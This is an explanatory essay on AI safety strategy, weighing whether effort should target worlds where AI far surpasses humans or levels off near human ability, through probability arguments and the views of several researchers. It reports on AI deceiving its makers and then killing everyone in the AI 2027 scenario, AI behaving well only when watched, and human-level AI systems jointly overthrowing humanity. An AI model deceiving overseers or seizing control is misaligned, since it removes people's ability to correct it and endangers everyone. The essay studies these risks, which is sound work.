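# Where AI Safety Effort Should Go When the Limits of Machine Intelligence Are Unknown

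## What is the choice between high-ceiling and low-ceiling worlds?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its gravest concern is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The field has limited money, few experienced researchers and perhaps little time, so the people in it must choose which dangers to prepare for. That choice depends in part on how capable AI can become, which nobody knows. AI might level off at about the ability of the best human experts, or it might far surpass all of humanity. Preparations for one of these futures may do little good in the other.

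The ceiling is the highest level of capability that AI can reach in practice, whatever sets the limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of AI that speeds up its own development, lists what might set it. Some limits apply to intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments to learn facts and may find chaotic systems impossible to predict. Energy and matter are also limited, because our solar system has only one star. Other limits may be much lower. Silicon chips may fall far short of what physics permits, neural networks may use computing power poorly, and training data lack much of what people know but never put into words. Progress might even stall before reaching any of these limits, because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord notes that writers on the subject sometimes implicitly assume that progress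 will stop only at the limits of intelligence itself.

In a low-ceiling world, AI levels off near the best humans or modestly above them, though it may be faster and far more numerous. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider such a future, but they think AI is unlikely to stop near human level if the combined abilities of many systems are counted. If no single system ever gets much past a human mind but computing power keeps growing, companies could within a few years run millions of copies, which would split up large problems as human firms and markets do. A drug company might set a hundred thousand AI chemists to work on one disease. They would have no ideas that a gifted human chemist could not have had, and they would all have to wait for the same slow experiments.

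In a high-ceiling world, AI can become vastly better than humans at nearly all tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. Genewein and colleagues set a concrete threshold for artificial superintelligence. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It would do this in virtually every field, in a tenth of the time or less.

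AI 2027, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, describes how such a system might arrive. A fictional company uses its AI systems to do AI research. By September 2027 it runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at this research than any human. Each copy thinks about fifty times as fast as a person, so the copies get through a year of work every week. By December the company has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The forecasters later moved their own date for superintelligence to 2034, the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

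These two worlds simplify a continuum. Genewein and colleagues ground their terms in a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. The score has no threshold that separates the two worlds. A system that matched human experts in every field but surpassed them in none would fall between the report's "human-level" AI, defined by the median person, and its superintelligence. Lower outcomes are also possible. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI settles into useful but narrow applications and never becomes generally intelligent.

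The ceiling also need not be equally high for every task. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists. He also points out that intelligence has no agreed scale. The same improvement in chess programs looks steady on the usual rating system but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so "twice as capable" has no clear meaning. Running many copies of an AI also blurs the distinction between the two worlds, since a million copies at human level might together do what no human organisation could. The two-world picture is still useful for reasoning about the extremes, as long as nobody expects the real ceiling to be exactly at either one.

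### Believing in a world and targeting it

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, in this case that the actual world is high-ceiling or that it is low-ceiling. Someone with a 20% credence in the high-ceiling world thinks the odds are four to one against it. A credence reflects what the person knows and does not affect where the ceiling is, and two people who have read the same evidence may reasonably give different figures.

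Targeting a world means choosing work by how well it would do if that world were the real one. A research group can do this without believing that world is more likely. A group that targets the high-ceiling world might look for ways to check reasoning that no human can follow. One that targets the low-ceiling world might focus on guarding the data centres where millions of copies of a human-level AI run.

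The online essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing the question of when people should believe that events will go badly from the question of when they should focus their effort on worlds where events do. *Different senses of alignment by default*, an essay on AI policy, illustrates this distinction. Alignment means giving an AI goals that its makers would endorse. The essay's author has a credence slightly below 50% that alignment is hard but achievable with special effort, but still targets that world because human choices make the most difference there. The author calls such futures "affectable worlds".

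Beliefs about the limits of AI are easily confused with decisions about which AI to prepare for. The Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines from 2017, include one named Capability Caution, which says that since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI. Taken literally, this is advice about belief, and it warns against confidence in a low ceiling without recommending confidence in a high one. When Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, asked researchers about the principle, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned it into advice about preparation. He said safety researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that, adding, "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." His advice assumes that preparing for the most capable AI also works well against weaker AI and takes little away from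 other work.

### Height, speed, alignment and catastrophe

Discussions of advanced AI often conflate how high the ceiling on AI capability is, how fast AI approaches it, how hard AI is to align, and how likely catastrophe is. Each can vary without the others changing, at least to a degree.

Height and speed separate most cleanly in the mathematics. Ord uses the standard equation for growth that levels off:

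dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

A is capability, k sets the pace of growth and K is the ceiling. While A is small, the last term hardly matters and growth is nearly exponential. As A nears K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Halving k makes every stage of growth take twice as long, but AI still ends at K. Ord also describes limits that affect only speed. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, progress depends heavily on how long each round takes, and some rounds are hard to shorten. A better training method may take months to design, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process may take decades. A minimum time per round would slow growth without lowering the ceiling.

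The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026 by the team behind AI 2027, describes a high ceiling reached slowly. In this scenario superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a video about the plan, describe a verified deal between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Many companies would be "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence", as Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan. The AI Futures Project offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. The treaty slows the pace of development, but the ceiling is as high as in AI 2027. Even a permanent ban would only hold AI below its ceiling, which is the level AI could reach if people kept building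 it. A low ceiling could also be reached quickly, if AI advanced to the level of a human expert within two years and then stopped improving.

A high ceiling on machine intelligence does not by itself mean catastrophe, because the outcome also depends on alignment. AI 2027 illustrates this with two endings that both reach superintelligence. Its advanced model is misaligned because training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, rewarded answers that looked honest whether or not they were. What happens next depends on how people respond. In one ending, the AI deceives its makers until it has enough robots, then kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, outside researchers join the project, the company moves to a design whose written reasoning people can monitor, and the superintelligence they build is aligned. Humanity survives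 this second ending, although Rodriguez and Cox count it as an irreversible concentration of power. AI 2027 is a story, so it is not evidence of how likely either ending is.

A low ceiling does not guarantee safety. The essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, supposes that AI systems no more capable than people try to overthrow humanity together. It estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the number could then grow. The systems might win through their numbers and resources. The likelihood of catastrophe therefore depends on how capable each system is, how many exist, what goals they have and what people do about them.

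Most debate in the literature is about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or about how difficult alignment is. Official scenarios also focus on the pace of progress. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its five futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* has four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. But slow progress up to 2030 is compatible with almost any ceiling on machine intelligence.

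Even the best-known sceptical position is largely about speed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform the economy over decades and to remain a tool under human control. They reject a fast takeoff and regard superintelligence, as usually conceived, as incoherent. They say they are not claiming that progress will stop at the world they describe, and that they do not know what comes after it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* and *Different senses of alignment by default* do discuss where to aim effort, but they divide the possible worlds by how difficult alignment is.

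Applying this reasoning to ceilings is an inference, and it holds only to the extent that a higher ceiling makes catastrophe more likely or harder to prevent. We have some reason to expect a connection. In AI 2027, for instance, the older model becomes less able to oversee its successor as the successor grows more capable. But if many human-level systems together would already be enough to defeat humanity, a higher ceiling adds less danger than it first appears to. And if alignment turned out to be easy at every level of ability, a conclusion about worlds where alignment is hard would barely apply to worlds where the ceiling is high.

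### The two arguments

According to the concentration argument, planning should centre on high-ceiling worlds, where AI could become vastly smarter than people. Such AI would be so much more dangerous than AI near the human level that these worlds may account for most of the total probability of catastrophe, even if they are unlikely. Yampolskiy's earlier advice to prepare for maximally capable AI is similar.

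According to the leverage argument, safety effort should go where it most improves the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. That may mean focusing on low-ceiling worlds even if they hold less of the risk, because a modest amount of extra work might prevent catastrophe there, while in a high-ceiling world it may happen whatever anyone does.

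## Why would an unlikely but vastly superhuman AI dominate planning?

The concentration argument has four steps:

1. Catastrophe is much more likely if AI comes to exceed human ability vastly than if it levels off near the human level.
2. The credence that AI can go that far is not negligible.
3. Most of the total probability of catastrophe therefore lies in high-ceiling worlds.
4. Safety effort should therefore go mainly to those worlds.

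The third step is a matter of arithmetic. A world's risk share is the fraction of the total probability of catastrophe that falls in that kind of world. Let p be the credence in a high-ceiling world, H the chance of catastrophe there, and L the chance of catastrophe in a low-ceiling world. The risk share of the high-ceiling world is then

pH / (pH + (1 − p)L)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 20% chance of a high ceiling and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if the ceiling is high (H) and 2% if it is low (L). The high-ceiling world contributes 10 percentage points of risk and the low-ceiling world 1.6, so 86% of the risk lies in the world this person considers less likely. But if L is 20% instead of 2%, the share drops to 38% and the third step fails. In general, high-ceiling worlds hold most of the risk when H/L exceeds the odds against a high ceiling. Those odds are 4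 to 1 if the chance of a high ceiling is 20%, and 99 to 1 if it is 1%. Since H cannot exceed 100%, the second case requires L to be below about 1%. The argument therefore holds for an unlikely high ceiling, but for a very unlikely one only if AI near the human level is almost harmless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made a more permissive calculation in 2001. He compared an AI that could decide humanity's whole future with one that merely ran traffic, and noted that on strict arithmetic a 0.1% chance of the first should weigh as much as a certainty of the second. He did not accept the strict arithmetic, but he did think that planners should consider the stakes as well as the probabilities. His factor of a thousand comes from the difference between billions of lives and a few million. It does not carry over to the choice between ceilings, because a catastrophe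 is just as bad in a low-ceiling world as in a high-ceiling one. (Very small probabilities also raise difficulties of their own.)

The fourth step does not follow from the other three without a further premise, that extra work in high-ceiling worlds removes risk roughly in proportion to how much risk is there. A disease may cause most of the deaths in a country and still be a poor target for the health budget if nobody has any idea how to treat it. A similar gap appears in the debate about when advanced AI will arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* separates the probability of each arrival date from the impact a strategy would have if AI arrived then. Some people favour planning for very early arrival because the risk of an AI takeover is higher then. Forethought accepts that this is important, but points out that a later arrival would give the field longer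 to build up its resources and understand the problem, so the riskier scenario may not be the one where work does the most good.

The Asilomar principle of Capability Caution supports only the second step, since it rules out setting p close to zero. Conn interprets it more strongly: until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, it is safer to assume no upper limits and plan accordingly. The researchers she interviewed broadly agreed with the principle, but for very different reasons. Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought it better to play safe because people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present. Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, which is a point about benefits. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed as a matter of scientific caution but worried that the principle would distract people from nearer dangers,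 such as job losses or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill all Americans. Such a terrorist might not need a vastly superhuman system. If Weld was right to worry more about this than about an AI acting on its own, L may be higher than the concentration argument assumes.

### Does the danger depend on a sudden leap?

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated AI risk with Yudkowsky on a blog they once shared, argued in 2017 that the main reason for society to work on it now was a scenario often called "foom". In this scenario, a small team greatly improves the design of its AI system. The improved system helps the team find more improvements, while the rest of the world, including rival AI teams, advances much less. Within hours to months, the system is better than everyone else combined at some decisive task, such as stealing resources or improving itself, and in effect it takes over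 the world.

Hanson justified singling out this scenario by comparing AI with organisations. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than most individuals, and in his view smarter too, yet they stay largely under control. Outsiders seldom need to understand how a company manages itself, because law, competition, social norms and politics restrain it. He expected the same restraints to work on AI as long as no single system could overpower all the others. In a local explosion, one system could, so safety would depend much more on its initial design. The only other reason he saw for working on AI risk was a wish to keep the present generation in tight control of all later ones, which he thought very hard to achieve and not obviously worthwhile. Since he considered a local explosion improbable, he concluded that such work might have much less social value than its supporters believed.

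He repeated the challenge in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stops sending cars to passengers, the firm will notice and replace it. If an AI that runs a company or an army stops obeying its owners, the result resembles a coup, and Hanson saw no reason to fear an AI coup much more than a human one. Liability insurance could cover bystanders. Sudden leaps would change this, but they would require AI progress to be far more "lumpy", or concentrated in a few big breakthroughs, than the history of innovation suggests. Hanson did not object to small groups with small budgets exploring unlikely scenarios, but he was puzzled that so many experts who rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenario still regarded early work on controlling AI as urgent.

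This challenges the first step of the concentration argument. Hanson said explicitly that neither expecting machines much smarter than people nor expecting them soon is enough to justify the worry. If he is right, the relevant probability is that of a high ceiling together with a sudden local leap, which must be lower than that of a high ceiling alone. But much of his argument depends on the comparison with firms and armies, which consist of people who can refuse orders, resign or warn outsiders. A company staffed by copies of one AI system might have nobody inside it who would do so.

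Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, answered Hanson with several reasons for urgency that do not require a sudden local leap. Property rights would probably not survive a large gap in ability between AI and humans, even if many AI systems advanced together. Superintelligent systems could also find ways to change people's beliefs and values, through propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments, and people without an equally capable and aligned AI to protect them might have no defence. Dai also argued that giving an AI the right values is an extra constraint, likely to make it more expensive to design and run, so if the first human-level systems are not aligned, aligned ones may never catch up. Finally, AI's share of the economy might grow slowly relative to the speed at which the machines operate but quickly by human standards, which would leave little time to fix anything.

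Dai's points about property and persuasion restore the link between a high ceiling and catastrophe, even if the change is gradual. But his economic points could apply almost as well to AI that never gets far beyond human ability but is cheaper than human workers and far more numerous, so they increase L as well as H. His reply therefore supports working on alignment early more than it supports concentrating that work on high-ceiling worlds.

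Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, notes that Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, two researchers on AI risk, had also dropped the assumption of a sudden leap. They still argued that, even if change was gradual, misaligned AI could lead to a future that human values no longer determine. By then, there was at least a published answer to Hanson's question of why people worried without expecting a leap.

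Hanson and Dai also disagreed about whether to wait. In the discussion under Dai's post, Hanson argued that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and that resources saved now would grow. Dai replied that this might be true of money but hardly of talent, since leaving researchers idle today does not produce more researchers later. He thought some of the philosophical problems might take a century, so a ten-year warning would be far too short. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much. He also said that AI with general human ability was not remotely close, and he offered to bet against Christiano's estimate of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years. But he advised waiting only until people could see in detail how AI systems do concrete tasks where a loss of control matters. AI agents now do many such tasks, so on his own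 terms much of the reason for delay has gone, whether or not a leap is coming.

Someone who accepts Hanson's low probability for sudden leaps might still plan around them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued in 2014 that these scenarios may deserve extra attention even though gradual change is more likely, because society would have the least warning and the fewest people already at work. A commenter on Dai's post argued that if the two scenarios are equally likely, and the gradual one would attract ten times as much funding once the evidence came in, then today's money should go to the sudden one. This is an attempt to supply the premise missing from the fourth step, since the first people to work on a neglected problem can often achieve more than those who come later.

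Brian Tomasik, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, called the point reasonable but doubted that it settles the matter, because sudden leaps may be so improbable that early work on gradual change still has the greater expected effect. Nick Bostrom had suggested that most preparations made before a slow transition would become obsolete as better solutions appeared. Tomasik answered that some early work lasts. For example, computer scientists proved limits on the efficiency of key algorithms decades ago, and those results will always hold. He also thought that studying the most likely future teaches more about other ways to influence it, such as international relations, while studying an improbable future in detail is of little use for anything else.

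Magnus Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* raises a more practical difficulty. The opportunity to influence the one system that eventually takes power may be smaller than it sounds, because people may have to identify that system in advance and could easily choose the wrong one. The argument from neglect also favours worlds with little warning, where the ceiling on machine intelligence may or may not be high.

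### Where trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without estimating how likely vastly superhuman AI is. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that humanity will probably survive if AI alignment can be handled the way most engineering is, by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, and fixing it. Worlds where AI kills everyone are therefore mostly worlds where this process fails, and people who want to reduce the risk should focus on those.

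A sudden jump in ability would break the process, because the first system to make the jump would have to be right on the first try. A deceptive AI that behaves well while people are watching would also break it. Wentworth thinks other failures are more robust. He describes a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, the software fails silently, and the customers are no better off. He believes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains AI to produce answers people rate highly, has the same flaw, because it corrects the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook.

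People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage, and the design works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. An honest AI adviser might help, but only if people could tell it was honest. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge between them, and hearing them debate would not help him much. Some faults also take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

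The gunpowder example is the closest to a high-ceiling world, because the lord's trouble comes from knowing less than his enemy. The dashboard and petrol examples need no such gap, and Wentworth says that human feedback hides problems even when the AI is not very capable. In his view, organisations have hidden their problems for a long time without killing everyone mainly because human extinction was hard to cause with twentieth-century abilities. More capable AI would remove that protection. But the worlds where trial and error fails overlap only partly with high-ceiling worlds, so his argument cannot simply replace the concentration argument.

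The missing premise came up in the comments on his essay. One commenter asked whether these worlds deserve focus only to the extent that people can still make progress in them. Technical fields usually advance by trial and error, so we should expect other methods to work less well. The commenter added that the quality of feedback varies by degree, and that researchers can sometimes restate a problem so that they can test small versions of it. The reply was that one of the main approaches is to make hidden problems visible enough to work on, which is why interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, is so valuable. That is largely a concession to the objection, because the aim becomes turning hopeless problems into ones that ordinary engineering can handle.

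Wentworth made a stronger claim in another exchange. He argued that more work on human feedback by alignment researchers would not change humanity's chances, because companies already fix the faults that their customers and engineers can see. A commenter objected that in cases of intermediate difficulty, human feedback might work only because researchers had improved it beforehand. Wentworth considered those cases rare enough to ignore. Alignment could be anything from very easy to very hard, so he thought it unlikely that commercial effort would fall short by just the small amount that researchers could add. The commenter replied that even if such cases made up only 5% of worlds, they might still be the best ones to work on. Wentworth said he was extremely suspicious of any claim that the best strategy is a marginal improvement. Even if he were almost certain that trial and error could produce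 a safe AI, he would look for the remaining risks that trial and error handles badly and use a different tool on them.

This is a reasonable case for choosing methods that few others are using. But those methods might still fail, and a person can be right that more of the usual work is useless without having a better alternative.

People also disagree about how often trial and error would fail. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms imagines a closely guarded AI comparable to a thousand very bright, fast-thinking people. He asks whether its makers could improve it step by step until it reliably let them correct it or shut it down. He estimates a 25% chance that a jump in ability ruins the attempt, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about what the makers want. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about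 11%. Harms presents these figures as thinking aloud, and he would still call the attempt reckless. He disagrees with Wentworth about whether anyone can know in advance that it would fail. Wentworth responded that people who try to infer an AI's inner goals from its behaviour usually fail to measure what they think they are measuring. If either of them is roughly right, trial and error is unreliable even for AI that is not vastly superhuman, so some of the danger Wentworth describes is present in low-ceiling worlds.

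### Solving the hard case first

Engineers have a separate reason to make pessimistic assumptions, and it does not depend on where the risk lies. As *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains, cryptographers designing a way to send private messages assume that an eavesdropper reads everything. They know this is usually false, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one, while a method that relies on the eavesdropper being absent may fail as soon as one appears. Similarly, alignment researchers sometimes look for a training method that would work even if nobody could inspect the inside of an AI, without believing that inspection will be impossible. The essay treats this as distinct from aiming effort at the worlds where it has the most marginal impact.

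Yudkowsky applied the idea to capability. In 2001 he compared a forecaster and an engineer planning a toll bridge. The cautious forecaster assumes that half as many drivers will come as expected. The cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks, because a bridge that can hold tanks can also hold a minivan. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), he took the engineer's assumption to its limit and argued that designers should ask what their AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be disastrous, only the AI's ignorance and weakness were keeping people safe, and the designers should have written a different program.

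Planning for a high ceiling is attractive to someone who does not know the limits of machine intelligence, because a solution built for a high ceiling would also work under a low one. The planner would not need an accurate estimate of how likely each is. Yampolskiy, too, pointed to cryptography as a model for his advice.

The reasoning fails if the hard case has no solution. Yudkowsky acknowledged that engineers can always choose assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. Cryptographers who discover this at least learn that they must keep the eavesdropper out by other means. Alignment researchers might similarly learn that nobody should build AI beyond a certain level. But if they spend all the available years looking for a solution that does not exist, and the ceiling turns out to be low, they will have neglected a problem they could have solved.

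Designing for the worst case can fail because of its cost, even when a solution exists. Yudkowsky hoped it would be cheaper than people feared. But if Dai is right that alignment makes AI more expensive to build and run, a company that pays for protection against superintelligence may lose its customers to one that does not, and its safer design will then protect few people.

The bridge comparison also assumes that the easy case is a lighter version of the hard one, but low-ceiling worlds have some dangers of their own. An AI that would stay harmless with unlimited power might still be stolen, and a thief could retrain it. A perfectly aligned system at one company also wouldn't stop Weld's terrorist from using a different one. Work on the hard case covers the easy case only for problems they share, such as an AI with the wrong goals, so work on the other problems needs separate funding.

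## Why might effort count for more where there is less danger?

The concentration argument rests on the assumption that extra work removes risk roughly in proportion to how much risk there is. The leverage argument is that it does not. An extra evening of revision matters most to a student on the borderline of passing an exam, and probably won't change the result of one who knows almost nothing or almost everything. If AI safety works the same way, the most dangerous worlds, like the safest, may be among the worst places to spend effort.

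### The success curve

Let p now stand for the chance of avoiding catastrophe in a given kind of world, rather than for a credence as before. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds, x, are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Solving for p gives the success curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope is e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))², which equals p(1 − p). A small increase d in the log-odds therefore raises the chance of success by about p(1 − p)d. The last column below shows the effect of an increase of 0.1, which improves the odds by about a tenth.

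| Chance of success, p | Odds of success | Log-odds, x | p(1 − p) | Gain from a push of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.1 points |

The gain at even odds is about 25 times the gain at 1% or 99%. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris suggests where such a curve might come from. Suppose the odds of success depend on the gap between people's progress on alignment and the difficulty of the problem, which nobody knows in advance. Extra work then changes the outcome only if the difficulty falls in the narrow range where people would fail without that work but succeed with it. When the chance of success is 1%, the problem is almost certainly far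 too hard to solve even with the extra work, and when the chance is 99%, people would almost certainly have solved it easily without that work.

The symmetry holds only for small improvements in the odds. A breakthrough that multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 99 would raise a 1% chance to 50% and a 50% chance to 99%, a gain of 49 percentage points in each case. A world already at 99% would gain less than one point. So ordinary effort achieves equally little in a nearly lost world and a nearly safe one, but a breakthrough could help the nearly lost world much more.

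The formula also takes the size of the push as given, although the same money and researchers might move the log-odds much further in one world than in another. Nobody has measured the curve, and its shape assumes that the difficulty probably lies in one region, with extreme values increasingly unlikely. If the difficulty were about equally likely to lie anywhere in a wide range, which is close to how Wentworth pictures it, the curve would be nearly a straight line with a gentle slope, and a little extra progress would count for the same small amount almost everywhere.

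### From hopeless projects to hopeless worlds

Yudkowsky used the curve in 2017 to explain why some projects are not worth helping. He wrote the dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment. In it, Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, intends to think about security once he has a working prototype. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, because raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be worth so much to the people who need the drones.

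Coral replies that hard work multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against a project are a million to one and some tactful advice makes success five times as likely, the odds against it are still 200,000 to one, and the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. If a project began at 15%, she says, it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

Coral's refusal depends on her being right about Topaz, whom she has never met. If the odds against him were really ten to one, a fivefold improvement in those odds would raise his chance from 9% to 33%. Even a 1% probability that she has misjudged him that badly would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the expected gain, which is about 600 times the gain her own estimate implies. Most of the value of helping a project that seems hopeless therefore comes from the possibility that it isn't.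 Coral might still achieve more at a better company.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* credits this dialogue and applies its reasoning to possible worlds instead of projects. A project that helps in worlds where the chance of doom is 50% is probably a better choice than one that helps where it is 1% or 99%. Shlegeris writes that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of doom well below 50%. For them, the steep part of the curve lies in worlds that are worse than they expect, and he thinks this is basically why they often study such scenarios. People who put the chance above 50% should instead aim at worlds that are better than they expect. Shlegeris says similar thinking is common among people who work on biological catastrophes.

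The same mathematics shows when the concentration argument works. If catastrophe is unlikely in every world, p, the chance of success, is close to 1 everywhere, and p(1 − p) is nearly the same as 1 − p, the chance of catastrophe. Extra work then removes risk roughly in proportion to how much there is, provided the push is equally large in each world. If catastrophe is almost certain in every world, p(1 − p) is nearly the same as p, and effort should instead go where success is more likely. An optimist who thinks high-ceiling worlds are the more dangerous kind can therefore favour them on both arguments. The two arguments give different answers for people who think high-ceiling worlds will mostly end in catastrophe.

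However, a person's overall estimate of the risk is only a crude guide to how much effort can achieve. An overall 50% chance of catastrophe might mean that the odds are even in every possible world. It might also mean that catastrophe is almost certain in half of them and very unlikely in the other half, in which case a little extra effort achieves about a twenty-fifth as much. Someone who expects AI to be almost certainly fatal if the ceiling on machine intelligence is high, and almost certainly harmless if it is low, is in the second position and would gain little by moving effort from one case to the other.

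Where to work also depends on how likely the planner thinks each world is. The slope at 50% is less than three times the slope at 90%, so a planner who thinks a 90% world is three times as likely as a 50% world has slightly more to gain from working on the 90% world.

### Affectable worlds

The policy essay that calls some futures "affectable worlds" reaches a similar conclusion without using the curve. It sorts views about alignment into five positions, from most to least hopeful:

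1. Advanced intelligence brings good behaviour with it, so a misaligned superintelligence may be impossible.
2. Misalignment is possible, but companies' ordinary commercial incentives are enough to prevent it.
3. Commercial incentives may fall short, but normal concern among employees, social norms and the usual policy responses make up the difference.
4. Alignment needs special effort, in research and in policy, and a realistic amount of it would be enough.
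5. Alignment is so hard that catastrophe is likely unless governments radically restrict the development of AI.

The author gives the third position substantial credence and the second and fifth smaller, roughly equal shares, but targets the fourth, arguing that it could dominate the decision even with a credence well below 50%. To compare the worlds, the author multiplies the probability of each by the value of an intervention there and by how tractable the intervention is. Special effort is mostly unnecessary under the first three positions, and the best available measures are very hard to carry out under the fifth. Under the fourth, outcomes vary widely depending on what people do. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), so this last reason comes close to restating the success curve.

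Part of the conclusion follows from how the essay defines the fourth kind of world. Special effort is by definition both necessary and sufficient there, so it must matter. Readers still have to decide how likely such worlds are, and whether a world with a high ceiling could be one of them.

The fifth position also shows that leverage depends on the kind of work as well as on the world. Where alignment research cannot succeed in time, an international agreement to stop building more capable AI still might. The author thinks such an agreement would be immensely difficult to coordinate and enforce, and worries that policies designed for the fifth position could do harm if the fourth is correct. A full comparison would have to subtract that harm, which the success curve leaves out.

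### Counting in log-odds

A pessimist who accepts the p(1 − p) rule may conclude that almost nothing is worth doing. Yudkowsky, who had come to regard survival as practically unattainable, later proposed that such people measure their work by how much it adds to humanity's log-odds of survival. On this scale, the success curve becomes a straight line, and doubling the odds always earns one bit of what he called "dignity", whether it raises the chance from 0.001% to 0.002% or from 50% to 67%. He offered this partly as a source of motivation, since it is hard to keep working when the chance of survival seems to stay near 0% whatever you do.

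The score looks more sensible when many people contribute. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds. Together they raise the chance to about 51%. The first project adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds 17, but the result depends equally on all ten and would be the same in any order.

One reader objected that the score can favour a lower chance of survival. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5% chance, and a second is equally likely to give it a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second is better, with an overall chance of 0.55%. But averaging the log-odds rates it the same as a plan with a 0.32% chance, so someone who goes by the score would pick the first. The reader added that such a person might avoid learning how bad the situation is, since the answer would spread the possible odds further apart and lower their average score.

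Someone replying in the same discussion accepted that the long-run aim is the plain probability of survival, but compared using log-odds to betting only a fraction of one's money, which makes sense for a gambler who expects to place many more bets. Log-odds are likewise a reasonable short-term target while the chance of survival is tiny, as long as there will be more opportunities to improve the odds and no prospect of a single large rescue.

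This defence makes the score a rule of thumb for people who are already sure they are at the bottom of the curve, but it does not help anyone choose between worlds. As another reader pointed out, a given improvement in log-odds counts the same at every point on the curve, so the score gives no reason to prefer worlds where success is a toss-up. Yudkowsky seems to have considered the slope when deciding how hard to work. He wrote that he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard.

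### What makes the push larger or smaller

The success curve shows how much a push of a given size helps, but not how large a push people can give. A similar dispute about AI timelines (estimates of when advanced AI will arrive) shows what that depends on. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, Daniel Kokotajlo (writing as kokotajlod, 2020) asked whether people should favour plans for an early arrival more than their estimate of its likelihood alone would justify. One possible reason was neglect, since fewer people would be working on safety if AI came soon.

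Forethought considered this question in January 2026 by comparing worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Neglect is a reason to focus on the earliest date, because governments and philanthropists would have had little time to get involved. With a later date, they might solve much of the problem without help from today's field, which would leave less risk to remove.

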